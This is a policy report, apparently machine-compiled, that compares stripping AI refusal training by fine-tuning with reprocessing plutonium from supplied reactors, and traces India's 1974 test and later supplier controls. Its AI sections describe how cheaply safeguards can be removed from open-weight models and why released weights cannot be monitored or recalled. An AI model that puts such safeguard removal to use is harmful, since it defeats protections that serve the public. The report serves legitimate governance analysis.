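# Removing AI safeguards by fine-tuning, compared with reprocessing fuel from supplied reactors

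## The comparison and the five questions that test it

Safeguard removal is any change to the numbers inside an AI model that undoes its training to decline harmful requests. Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used nuclear reactor fuel. In both cases, a supplier provides something with peaceful or general uses that also contains something dangerous. The dangerous part is hard to get at, but the recipient can reach it by taking one further step. Supplier states have worked for decades to control reprocessing, with mixed results. Whether anyone could control safeguard removal after an AI model is released depends on how alike the two steps are.

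### Weights, training and refusals

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the training algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes, so that performance improves. Developers don't write in the model's knowledge by hand or keep its chemistry and virology in a separate file. Running the model also requires its architecture (the plan of how the units connect). According to the guide to model components in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), anyone with both the weights and the architecture can run or further train the model with very little computing power. In practice, whoever holds the weights can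 run, copy and alter the model.

The first and most expensive stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and acquires most of its knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further, much smaller training that changes how an existing model behaves. For instance, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Refusal training is fine-tuning that the developer does before release, using examples of declining harmful requests.

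Refusal training mostly seems to leave the knowledge behind a refused answer in the model, which matters a good deal to the comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task brings the hidden capability back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists an accident risk in which fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data unintentionally erodes a model's safety behaviour.

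An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send in requests, so it can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts. It loses these controls when people download the weights and run the model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody monitors them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says they usually lag by only several months. The latter also says open-weight models have real benefits, including safety research by outsiders and a less concentrated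 distribution of power, so a rule against releasing them would sacrifice some of these benefits.

Safeguards can also be removed from a model whose weights the developer keeps private, because many developers sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer orders the training and the developer runs it on its own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) bases its case against restricting downloads mainly on this, arguing that limiting distribution leaves the underlying weakness in place, since Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, as well as that of the open-weight Llama 2. The argument is right about the weakness but overlooks a practical difference. A developer that runs the job receives the customer's data first and still has the weights afterwards, so it can refuse the job or delete the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*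 (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that safeguard removal also affects closed models but is irreversible and far cheaper with public weights (under $200 of computing for one version of Llama 2-Chat).

### Reactors and spent fuel

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. According to Scientific American, usually around 5 percent of the fuel in American plants is uranium 235, and most of the rest is uranium 238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium 238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can sustain one. Spent fuel therefore contains uranium, waste products and some plutonium. It is also intensely radioactive, and Energy for Growth Hub warns that anyone who tried to get at reactor fuel without specialised industrial equipment could receive a lethal dose within minutes. Reprocessing separates the plutonium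 chemically so that it can be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb. The bomb India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ranks reprocessing and enrichment (raising the share of uranium 235) as the stages of nuclear material production most sensitive for the spread of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civil nuclear material through accounting and inspections, which are known in the nuclear field as safeguards. This report always calls them "IAEA safeguards" and uses "safeguards" alone to mean protections in AI models.

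### The parallel, part by part

| | Nuclear case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier provides | A reactor, often with its fuel | The weights of a released model |
| What is dangerous in it | Plutonium in the spent fuel | Knowledge acquired in pretraining |
| What stands in the way | Radiation, and the need for a chemical plant | Refusal training |
| The further step | Reprocessing | Safeguard removal |
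| What the step yields | Separated plutonium | A model that answers |

Some rows of the comparison fit better than others. A reactor goes to one known customer under a contract, while an open-weight release is available to everyone at once, including people the developer will never hear of. A model also contains its knowledge on the day of release, whereas the plutonium a reactor produces builds up only as it runs in the recipient's country, which gives the supplier time to bargain over where the spent fuel goes.

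The two sides probably differ most in the barrier. Spent fuel is naturally radioactive, and a recipient cannot switch that off. The developer added refusals late and with comparatively little effort, using the same kind of procedure that a user can later apply to remove them. So although "reprocessing" and "safeguard removal" are in the same row, reprocessing is an industrial undertaking and safeguard removal need not be.

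Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, whereas removing safeguards leaves a model's knowledge spread through its weights and takes away only its tendency to refuse. A user who asks about a pathogen gets text, and would still have to make the pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons. A state with separated plutonium has the ingredient of a bomb that is hardest to obtain, but a model's refusals may never have been the main obstacle for someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon. However, an altered model can be copied and used by many people, while a given kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb.

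The comparison covers only dangerous knowledge that the model already has. Training a model on new material to make it better at a dangerous task is called capability-adding fine-tuning. Reprocessing has no counterpart to this, because a chemical plant can't extract more plutonium than the reactor made.

### Earlier comparisons of AI with nuclear technology

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed technical comparison, but it likens AI training to uranium enrichment rather than fine-tuning to reprocessing. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both chains are long, expensive and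 in principle open to monitoring. The AI chain may be easier to police because some steps in chip production have a single company, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on this concentration to propose an international AI agency and an agreement that would let only compliant states import the most advanced chips.

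Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. Chips are not radioactive, so border checks for nuclear material will not find them. Enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. They also see "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". They reason that knowledge of bomb design copies as easily as weights do, but history suggests that such knowledge is often not enough to get a bomb because the material remains out of reach. By contrast, a person with moderate expertise who downloads released weights avoids the huge computing costs of training.

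A supplied reactor only partly answers the objection that a parallel is missing. Its recipient, like someone who fine-tunes a finished model, starts after an expensive process is complete. But the plutonium in spent fuel is still a physical material in a known place, and its owner cannot post it online. The comparison does draw attention to the period after supply. Controls on chips and training affect who can make a capable model, but they do little to restrain someone who fine-tunes a finished one.

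In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or institutions, and responds to the many writers who think the two domains are too different for such comparisons to help. She sorts the works by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Her main finding is that much of this use of the nuclear precedent doesn't require the domains to be closely alike. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and some use the bold proposals of the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI discussable. Hatz argues that differences can also be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. That seems the right standard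 for the reprocessing comparison as well. If safeguard removal differs from reprocessing in some definite respect, that difference shows which controls are not worth copying.

Hatz's account of the 43 works does not mention reprocessing, and separate searches found no publication that compares it with safeguard removal in detail. Klyman and Piliero (2024) come closest in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they mention both steps within a few paragraphs. They argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that "no narrow capability" similarly divides peaceful from harmful AI. They add that fine-tuning with "additional dangerous data" removes a model's guardrails easily and cheaply. That phrase does not distinguish removing safeguards from fine-tuning that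 adds capabilities, and the two may differ a lot in difficulty.

Klyman and Piliero also oversimplify the nuclear side of the comparison. They describe enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, which is at least contested for reprocessing. *The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024) treats the closed fuel cycle, in which operators reprocess spent fuel, as a civil alternative to storing it as waste, and reports a judgement by Taebi and Kadak that the closed cycle is more economical but generally much riskier. The Daily Climate's *Recycling nuclear waste may sound smart, but it’s splitting the atom world in two* reports that companies such as Oklo and Curio want to run reactors on recycled spent fuel, while critics object that this could make plutonium easier to obtain. The line between peaceful and military use depends partly on where governments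 chose to draw it, and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civil nuclear technology, began without a firm one. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how trade under that programme sped up the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

Other critics raise different objections. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the commentary finds no AI input that does, including chips. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, argues that AI lacks an obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, which makes it hard to trade access to the benefits for limits on dangerous uses. Both objections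 are about AI as a whole. The nuclear comparison might fit a single step after release better or worse than it fits the whole field, so that step needs its own test.

### Five questions for a narrow step

A narrow step, in the sense used from here on, is one that scores well on these questions:

- Does it have few legitimate uses?
- Is there no way round it?
- Are its inputs scarce?
- Can outsiders see it happen?
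- Can somebody refuse it beforehand or reverse it afterwards?

The five questions were devised for this comparison, and no treaty or earlier paper lists them as a set. Scarcity and visibility overlap with excludability and detectability, two of the properties that Sastry and colleagues say make computing power governable. Each answer is a matter of degree, and few cases bear on all five questions. The answers also can't simply be added up. A step that does well on every other question can still be a poor place for controls if it is easy to bypass. A step with many honest users may still be worth controlling if somebody is in a position to sort the requests.

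Legitimate use matters because a ban on something thousands of honest people do every day falls mostly on them, and the authority in charge spends its time on exemptions. Whether a step passes this test also depends on how it is described. Fine-tuning in general fails, because ordinary customisation depends on it. Safeguard removal has far fewer honest users, but it has some. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning. Somebody has to do that fine-tuning to find out. But a rule against safeguard removal needs a way to tell it from other fine-tuning, which uses the same underlying procedure. Civil and military reprocessing can also use the same chemistry, but reprocessing is rare enough for a rule to cover all of it.

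Alternative routes matter because people who are blocked from one route look for another. Reprocessing is how a state gets separated plutonium from spent fuel. A state could instead enrich uranium for a bomb, but that is also hard. With AI, the alternatives look easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. They can also download a different model that refuses less. An alternative should count against a step only to the extent that it takes similar resources and gives a similar result, so a trick that extracts one answer in twenty is a poor substitute for a model that never refuses.

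Scarce inputs, such as materials, equipment, money or skill, give a controller something to withhold. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear catastrophe, told Scientific American that the hardest step in getting a nuclear weapon is having enough of the material. The expensive input for removing AI safeguards is the pretrained model, which an open-weight release gives away. The other inputs are some computing time, modest skill and a set of examples, which can be very small. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning.

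A rule can be enforced only if outsiders can see when someone breaks it. An outsider here is anyone other than the person taking the step, such as a supplier, an inspector or a company that rents out chips. Klyman and Piliero observe that large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice, and Sastry and colleagues point out that much nuclear inspection relies on the radioactive emissions of uranium and plutonium. Altered model weights emit no such radiation, though some are published. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* refers to analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards or to perform harmful tasks. Such analyses count published models and would miss a copy that someone altered and kept on a private machine.

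A supplier state or AI developer can try to refuse reprocessing or fine-tuning beforehand, or to reverse it afterward. Supplier states secured consent rights, which let them approve or refuse the reprocessing of fuel that they supplied or that a recipient used in their equipment. A developer that offers hosted fine-tuning has similar control, and it can also delete the altered model. Once the weights are public, nobody has to ask the developer for permission, and the first International AI Safety Report (2025), as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says that existing copies cannot all be rolled back. Reversal has limits on the nuclear side too. Inspectors can count separated plutonium, and a supplier with the right clause in its contract can demand it back, but the state keeps the experience of having separated it.

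## India's 1974 test and the reactor Canada supplied

India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Canada had no right of consent over reprocessing, only a promise about how India would use the reactor. In April 1956 the two governments agreed on a research reactor for Trombay, near Bombay, under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to the summary of the agreement in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, send experts, and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, local labour and materials, and would use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The two sides left open who would supply the fuel.

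The reactor ran on natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, does this well. The United States sold India 21 tons of it, and the "US" in the reactor's name, CIRUS, refers to that contribution. The contract limited the heavy water to research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". Joseph Sisco's *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), a State Department briefing with legal and intelligence papers attached, dates the contract to March 1956 in one paper and March 1960 in another.

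IAEA safeguards did not yet exist in 1956, and the agreement contained no inspection terms. Canada tried to add some before the reactor started up in July 1960. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960) records a conversation in which a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed an American official the resulting terms in a confidential letter from Canada to Prime Minister Nehru. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India promised to use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together, and it would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. Canada conceded in the letter that this was impossible, because Indian and Canadian elements would sit in the same reactor and nobody could tell which plutonium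 came from which.

The American replied that he thought Canada had no controls at all. Williamson, speaking off the record, largely agreed, explaining that by the time the issue came to a head, Canada was so deeply involved in the project that it had to settle for what it could get. Three days later he said that if Canada had walked away, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel, and that Canada feared a failure would damage its reputation. A supplier has very little bargaining power left if it waits to settle the conditions until the equipment is on site.

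### How plutonium forms, and what reprocessing does

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium 238. When a uranium 238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium 239, which is unstable. Half of the uranium 239 turns into neptunium within about 23 minutes, and half of the neptunium turns into plutonium 239 in a little over two days. This happens in every reactor whose fuel contains uranium 238, whatever the reactor's purpose.

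The plutonium is scattered through the fuel among the fragments of split uranium atoms. Those fragments give off most of the radiation, so workers have to handle spent fuel by remote control from behind thick shielding.

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they react differently. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and uses those differences to draw off the uranium and the plutonium, leaving the waste products behind. In principle this is easier than enrichment, which has to separate two chemically almost identical forms of the same element. The difficulty is mostly in the engineering, because the chemistry takes place in areas too radioactive for anyone to enter, where broken equipment is hard to repair. The radiation that made the plutonium dangerous to approach stays with the waste, so people can store, move and machine the separated plutonium with far less shielding.

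### The plant at Trombay

India's government authorised a reprocessing plant, under the name Project Phoenix, in July 1958. Construction began in 1961 and the plant opened in mid-1964. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the nuclear programme, praised it at the inauguration as the work of India's own scientists and engineers.

India built the reprocessing plant itself, but the engineering designs were American. Bhabha had bought them in 1959 from Vitro International, whose parent company had designed and built a reprocessing plant for the American weapons programme at Hanford, in Washington State. A 1954 law had opened much of that knowledge to commercial sale, and reprocessing caused less alarm then than it did later. Indian engineers adapted the designs to local conditions and learned by doing the work. Because India had built the plant itself, it accepted no outside inspection there.

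As president of the 1955 United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva, Bhabha told delegates that nuclear power would soon give many nations fissile material, from which bombs were "a relatively small step". He also opposed IAEA safeguards, arguing that they infringed the sovereignty of countries that needed help.

The plant also had a civil purpose. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, and its long-term plan was to burn plutonium in breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. The plan was genuine. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) describes a relatively large Indian programme for separating civil plutonium, linked to breeder reactors, and BARC, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, reports that the Trombay plant has reprocessed spent fuel for more than six decades. Of the plutonium the plant separated before the test,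 21.8 kilograms went into a small research reactor called Purnima, several times the amount used in the explosion. A supplier looking at the plant in 1964 could not have told from the building which use would come first.

### How much fuel makes one bomb

Canadian inspectors calculated in 1968 that the reactor could yield up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to declassified telegrams reported in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). India designed the Trombay plant to take about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and the device it tested held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. If those 20 tonnes contained the full 12 kilograms, one bomb required roughly 10 tonnes of spent fuel.

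If a year's fuel filled the plant, then:

- 12 kilograms of plutonium ÷ 20 tonnes of fuel = 0.6 kilograms per tonne
- 6 kilograms for one bomb ÷ 0.6 kilograms per tonne = 10 tonnes of fuel

So one bomb took roughly ten tonnes of CIRUS fuel. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the reactor discharged as much fuel each year as the plant could process. If it discharged less, each tonne held more plutonium and fewer tonnes were enough, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Plutonium made up well under a tenth of one percent of the fuel, so India had to process tonnes of lethally radioactive metal in a shielded plant to collect a few kilograms.

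The yearly rate agrees with an American intelligence estimate of August 1972, attached to Sisco's briefing, that India was producing enough plutonium for about two bombs a year. Outsiders' estimates of the stockpile were much less reliable, because inspectors can count plutonium only where a state lets them in. The same document put the stockpile at 10 to 12 bombs' worth, while State Department analysts had written in January 1972 of 20 to 30 weapons. After the test, Canadian officials told the American embassy in Ottawa that India should have between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for 8 to 16 bombs at 6 kilograms each. The embassy's cable (State Department, 1974) describes the figure as closer to a guess than an estimate, and the official responsible for it privately thought the true amount could be considerably higher.

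### What came from abroad and what India built

| Stage | From abroad | From India |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Canadian design, equipment, experts and training; American heavy water | Site, labour and local materials |
| Fuel | Up to 100 Canadian fuel elements | Uranium mining and fuel manufacture |
| Reprocessing plant | Engineering designs from an American company | Adaptation, construction and operation |
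| Explosive device | Scientific education in the United States and Europe | Design, manufacture and testing |

India's share grows towards the bottom of the table, but foreign help doesn't disappear. According to the 1972 estimate, the Indian atomic energy department employed several thousand scientists who had studied in the United States and Europe. Indian engineers had also practised for the harder projects by building a small research reactor, Apsara, from British drawings in 1955 and 1956. None of this assistance broke a rule at the time. Canada and the United States could attach conditions to the reactor and the heavy water, but it is hard to see what conditions anyone could have attached to a scientist's education.

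The reactor first used Canadian fuel elements, but by 1972 it was running on uranium mined in India. A supplier of enriched uranium can stop deliveries if it objects to what the customer is doing, but when a reactor runs on natural uranium, the supplier loses that leverage once the customer can make its own fuel.

The bomb was also cheap for a country that already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the staff. According to the 1972 estimate, India had spent almost $900 million on its civil nuclear programme since 1954, and producing a few bombs would add only $10 million to $20 million a year. But after the reactor started running, India needed about four more years and a shielded chemical plant before it could separate any plutonium.

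### Warnings before the test

The suppliers had plenty of warning. An American satellite photographed the reactor and the reprocessing plant in February 1966. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors were unsettled to find that India had removed reactor fuel early enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium. Around the autumn of 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on plutonium production, which led Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, to warn India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

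Nobody outside India could see the decision to test. The historian George Perkovich, whom the National Security Archive quotes, conjectures that work on the components began in spring 1972 and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved final preparations that September. The August estimate, made between those two steps, put the chances of a test in the next several years at roughly even. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that India had decided to go ahead and correctly named the desert, but the Americans discounted his report because it was not his ministry's official view. In January 1974 the American embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years.

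On 18 May 1974 India set off the device underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test surprised the United States. According to an American review that July, this was partly because President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who ran his foreign policy, had shown little interest in the spread of nuclear weapons, and the intelligence agencies had followed their lead.

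Better intelligence might not have changed much. Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses. David Schneider (1974) reported this conclusion in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, sent from the New Delhi embassy on the day of the test. Officials who foresaw a test had no agreed way to prevent one, and the embassy in Ottawa had warned in 1972 that pressure on India would make a test more likely.

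### Did a "peaceful" explosion break the promise?

India argued that a nuclear explosion could count as the peaceful use it had promised. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in several countries seriously considered using nuclear explosives to dig canals and reservoirs, and Indian officials told the Americans that such work would not violate the commitment. The National Security Archive summarises India's position as insisting on the freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives.

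The United States had rejected this reading well before the test. On 16 November 1970, American diplomats in Bombay argued in a note to India's atomic energy commission that developing a nuclear device to excavate a harbour amounts to developing one that can destroy a city, because the technology is the same. They specified that plutonium from CIRUS could not be used in any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. Canada took the same view of nuclear explosions in general, and after the test it held that India had also breached a 1971 understanding between the two governments.

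The American argument is convincing about the device but weaker about the contract. The contract restricted the purposes for which India could use the heavy water, whereas the American note made a claim about technology. The note relied on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons give up all nuclear explosives, but India had refused to sign the treaty and had bought the heavy water years before it existed. American officials also accepted that peaceful nuclear explosions were a real category. A 1972 interagency study proposed that the United States offer to carry them out for India, and Sisco's office objected only that India was very unlikely to accept.

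Worse, under India's reading a supplier gains almost nothing from the words "peaceful purposes", because a state may build a bomb as long as it plans to use it for excavation. India had also known the American interpretation for three and a half years when it tested. Raja Ramanna, who directed the Trombay centre at the time, conceded in 1997 that the test had been a bomb and "not all that peaceful". His remark weakens the claim of civil intent, but it can't establish what the parties had agreed four decades earlier. The underlying problem, which the 1972 estimate had already identified, was that the parties had never agreed on what "peaceful purposes" meant. On balance, Canada and the United States had the better case about what the promise was for, but they had accepted wording loose enough for India to dispute it.

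In 1972 American lawyers had reasoned that plutonium for a test would probably come from CIRUS, since the other reactors built with American help were under inspection. After the test, the American government still wanted to establish whether American heavy water had helped to make the plutonium in the device. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged the government to raise the matter with India, because silence would undermine the 1970 warning and other countries were watching. It also advised waiting until the end of separate talks about Tarapur, a power station with American reactors and fuel.

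In public, American officials emphasized Canada's role. Kissinger told reporters that the material had come from a Canadian reactor without proper controls, according to *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024), a campaign article from Artistes pour la Paix. Canadian officials replied several times that the heavy water had come from the United States. Canadian technical staff worried that their reactors would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

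The available penalties were awkward for the suppliers to use. The legal paper in Sisco's briefing had found only one penalty within the atomic agreements that might hurt India, stopping the supply of enriched uranium for Tarapur. That could eventually deprive India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity, but India might then refuse to repay $15 million for fuel and a $73 million loan. The United States let a shipment go ahead in June 1974. Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union supplied India instead. Supplier states later tightened their export rules together, partly so that a customer could not change suppliers to avoid them. These measures did not recover the plutonium India had already separated, and India kept the Trombay plant.

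## How supplier states restricted reprocessing after 1974

Canada had relied on India's promise to use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier states began to restrict reprocessing itself. They agreed among themselves to restrict sales of reprocessing plants, claimed a veto over what customers did with spent fuel, and in some cases arranged to take the fuel back.

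Supplier states had to impose many of their restrictions on reprocessing outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) describes the usual reading of the treaty, under which nuclear technology was legitimate if its owner called it peaceful, it had some possible civil use, and the IAEA inspected it. A reprocessing plant could meet all of these conditions and still bring its owner close to having a bomb. In the mid-1970s France was negotiating to sell such a plant to Pakistan, and West Germany was pursuing a deal with Brazil that included reprocessing and enrichment.

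### An agreement among the sellers

The United States responded by organising the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began with 15 exporting countries, including France, which had not yet joined the treaty. The group agreed on guidelines in 1977, and the IAEA published them in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Eight governments, including France, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, had sent the agency similar letters on 11 January that year. According to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from the treaty-verification group VERTIC, the guidelines contain a "trigger list" of exports subject to common conditions. They also cover transfers of reprocessing plants and technology.

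Suppliers' original rules on reprocessing were mild and still allowed them to sell plants. The rules said that suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, wording that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) was still using three decades later. If suppliers did transfer a plant, they should encourage the buyer to accept an alternative to a purely national one.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group later tightened this paragraph. Under the amended text, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), suppliers should not authorise the transfer of a reprocessing plant, or the technology for one, unless the recipient meets every criterion on a list that begins with membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's current guidelines keep this structure, but they still use the word "should", and each government applies them through its own export licences.

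US law also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to any country that agrees to supply reprocessing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The law exempts sales connected with an international agreement to which the United States subscribes. The president can also waive this requirement, and the waiver takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

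### A veto over spent fuel

The guidelines restrain sellers of reprocessing plants, but India had built its own. To influence a customer that can build its own plant, a supplier needs a say over the spent fuel. American law provides for this in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the United States to conclude a framework agreement, usually called a 123 agreement, before it exports reactors or their fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the requirements for these agreements much stricter.

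Section 123 now lists nine conditions for a customer without nuclear weapons. The seventh, in the U.S. Code, contains the consent right, under which the customer guarantees that it will get American approval before reprocessing any material the United States supplied. The guarantee also covers material "used in or produced through the use of" a supplied reactor, so the customer needs approval to reprocess any fuel that has been through an American-supplied reactor, wherever the uranium came from. This avoids Canada's old difficulty of telling which plutonium came from its own fuel.

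Other conditions, none of which India had accepted in 1956, support the veto. IAEA safeguards on the supplied material and equipment must continue permanently. If the customer explodes a nuclear device or abandons its agreement with the IAEA, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied and of any plutonium made with it.

When a customer asks to reprocess, the two governments negotiate what the law calls a subsequent arrangement. The US energy secretary must publish a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, send Congress a report with the reasons, and normally wait 15 days while Congress is in session. A stricter test applies to plants that had not handled spent fuel before 10 March 1978, when the Non-Proliferation Act became law. The secretaries of state and energy must judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation.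 They must mainly consider whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the customer could turn the plutonium into a bomb. For older plants, the energy secretary need only "attempt to ensure" such warning.

The timely-warning test depends on how fast a state could act, whatever its intentions. That is sensible after the Indian case, in which officials spent years guessing at intentions and were mostly wrong. But a state with separated plutonium has already done most of what a weapon requires, so a strict reading of the test would rule out many civil plants. In practice, the outcome depends heavily on the judgement of the administration applying the test.

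American law does not require a customer to give up reprocessing altogether, but the United Arab Emirates promised to in its 2009 agreement. A State Department spokesman called that agreement "the gold standard", and some experts want every new agreement to include the same commitment. India, in contrast, has American consent to reprocess under an agreement that took effect in 2008, on condition that it first build a new plant under IAEA safeguards.

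In 1981 GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, reviewed the 1978 law in *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978*. No country had acknowledged a further nuclear explosion, and more states had joined the treaty. But demand for reprocessing and enrichment technology had also been lower than expected. Technology is easier to withhold when few customers want it, so it is hard to know how much credit the law deserves. Other suppliers had also gone ahead with sensitive sales over American objections.

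### Taking the fuel back

A supplier can also remove the spent fuel, which leaves the customer with nothing to reprocess. Russia's arrangement for Bushehr, the nuclear power station it was building in Iran, is the best-known example. Under the terms as they stood in 2004, Russia would provide fresh fuel, and Iran would return the spent fuel to Russia for storage and suspend work at its known enrichment plants. The United States had earlier offered to store limited amounts of foreign spent fuel. According to a 1981 GAO review, the aim was to give certain countries a credible alternative to reprocessing.

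Fuel return avoids arguments about what "peaceful purposes" means, but the spent fuel stays in the country until it is shipped back. Henry Sokolski, who wrote the preface to the report by Gilinsky and colleagues, objected that freshly discharged fuel is hazardous to pack for a long journey. A government set on making bombs might accept the danger of a much shorter trip to a hidden plant. He added that IAEA inspectors reviewed the camera recordings from Iran's fuel stores only once every 90 days, and he thought Iran could make its first weapon within that time.

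Sokolski's objection is weaker if the customer still has to build a hidden reprocessing plant. Regularly removing spent fuel also limits how much of it a country can accumulate, but an AI developer cannot recall released weights.

### Two French plants

South Korea's purchase of a reprocessing plant in the 1970s was cancelled, though the United States did not rely mainly on a consent right to stop it. According to a secret report to Kissinger published by the National Security Archive (2017), President Park Chung-hee had reportedly told his scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977. His government was also buying a pilot reprocessing plant from France. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a State Department memorandum of November 1975, Habib and Lord (1975) warned that the plant could produce enough weapons-grade plutonium for several bombs a year if South Korea abandoned its treaty commitments.

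The United States could not use its veto over American fuel to stop France from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant, but South Korea also wanted American nuclear assistance. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff, describes a proposed instruction to the American embassy in Seoul. The embassy would ask South Korea not to go ahead with the plant and point out that the purchase could jeopardise this assistance, in particular a pending loan for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor.

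Seoul at first resisted giving up the plant. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), South Korean officials called it a "learning tool", said that cancelling the contract would be impossible, and suggested that the United States accept the plant and inspect it as needed. They also said they had turned to France because American organisations had not replied when they asked for help with reprocessing in 1972. They resented the different treatment of Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from the same supplier.

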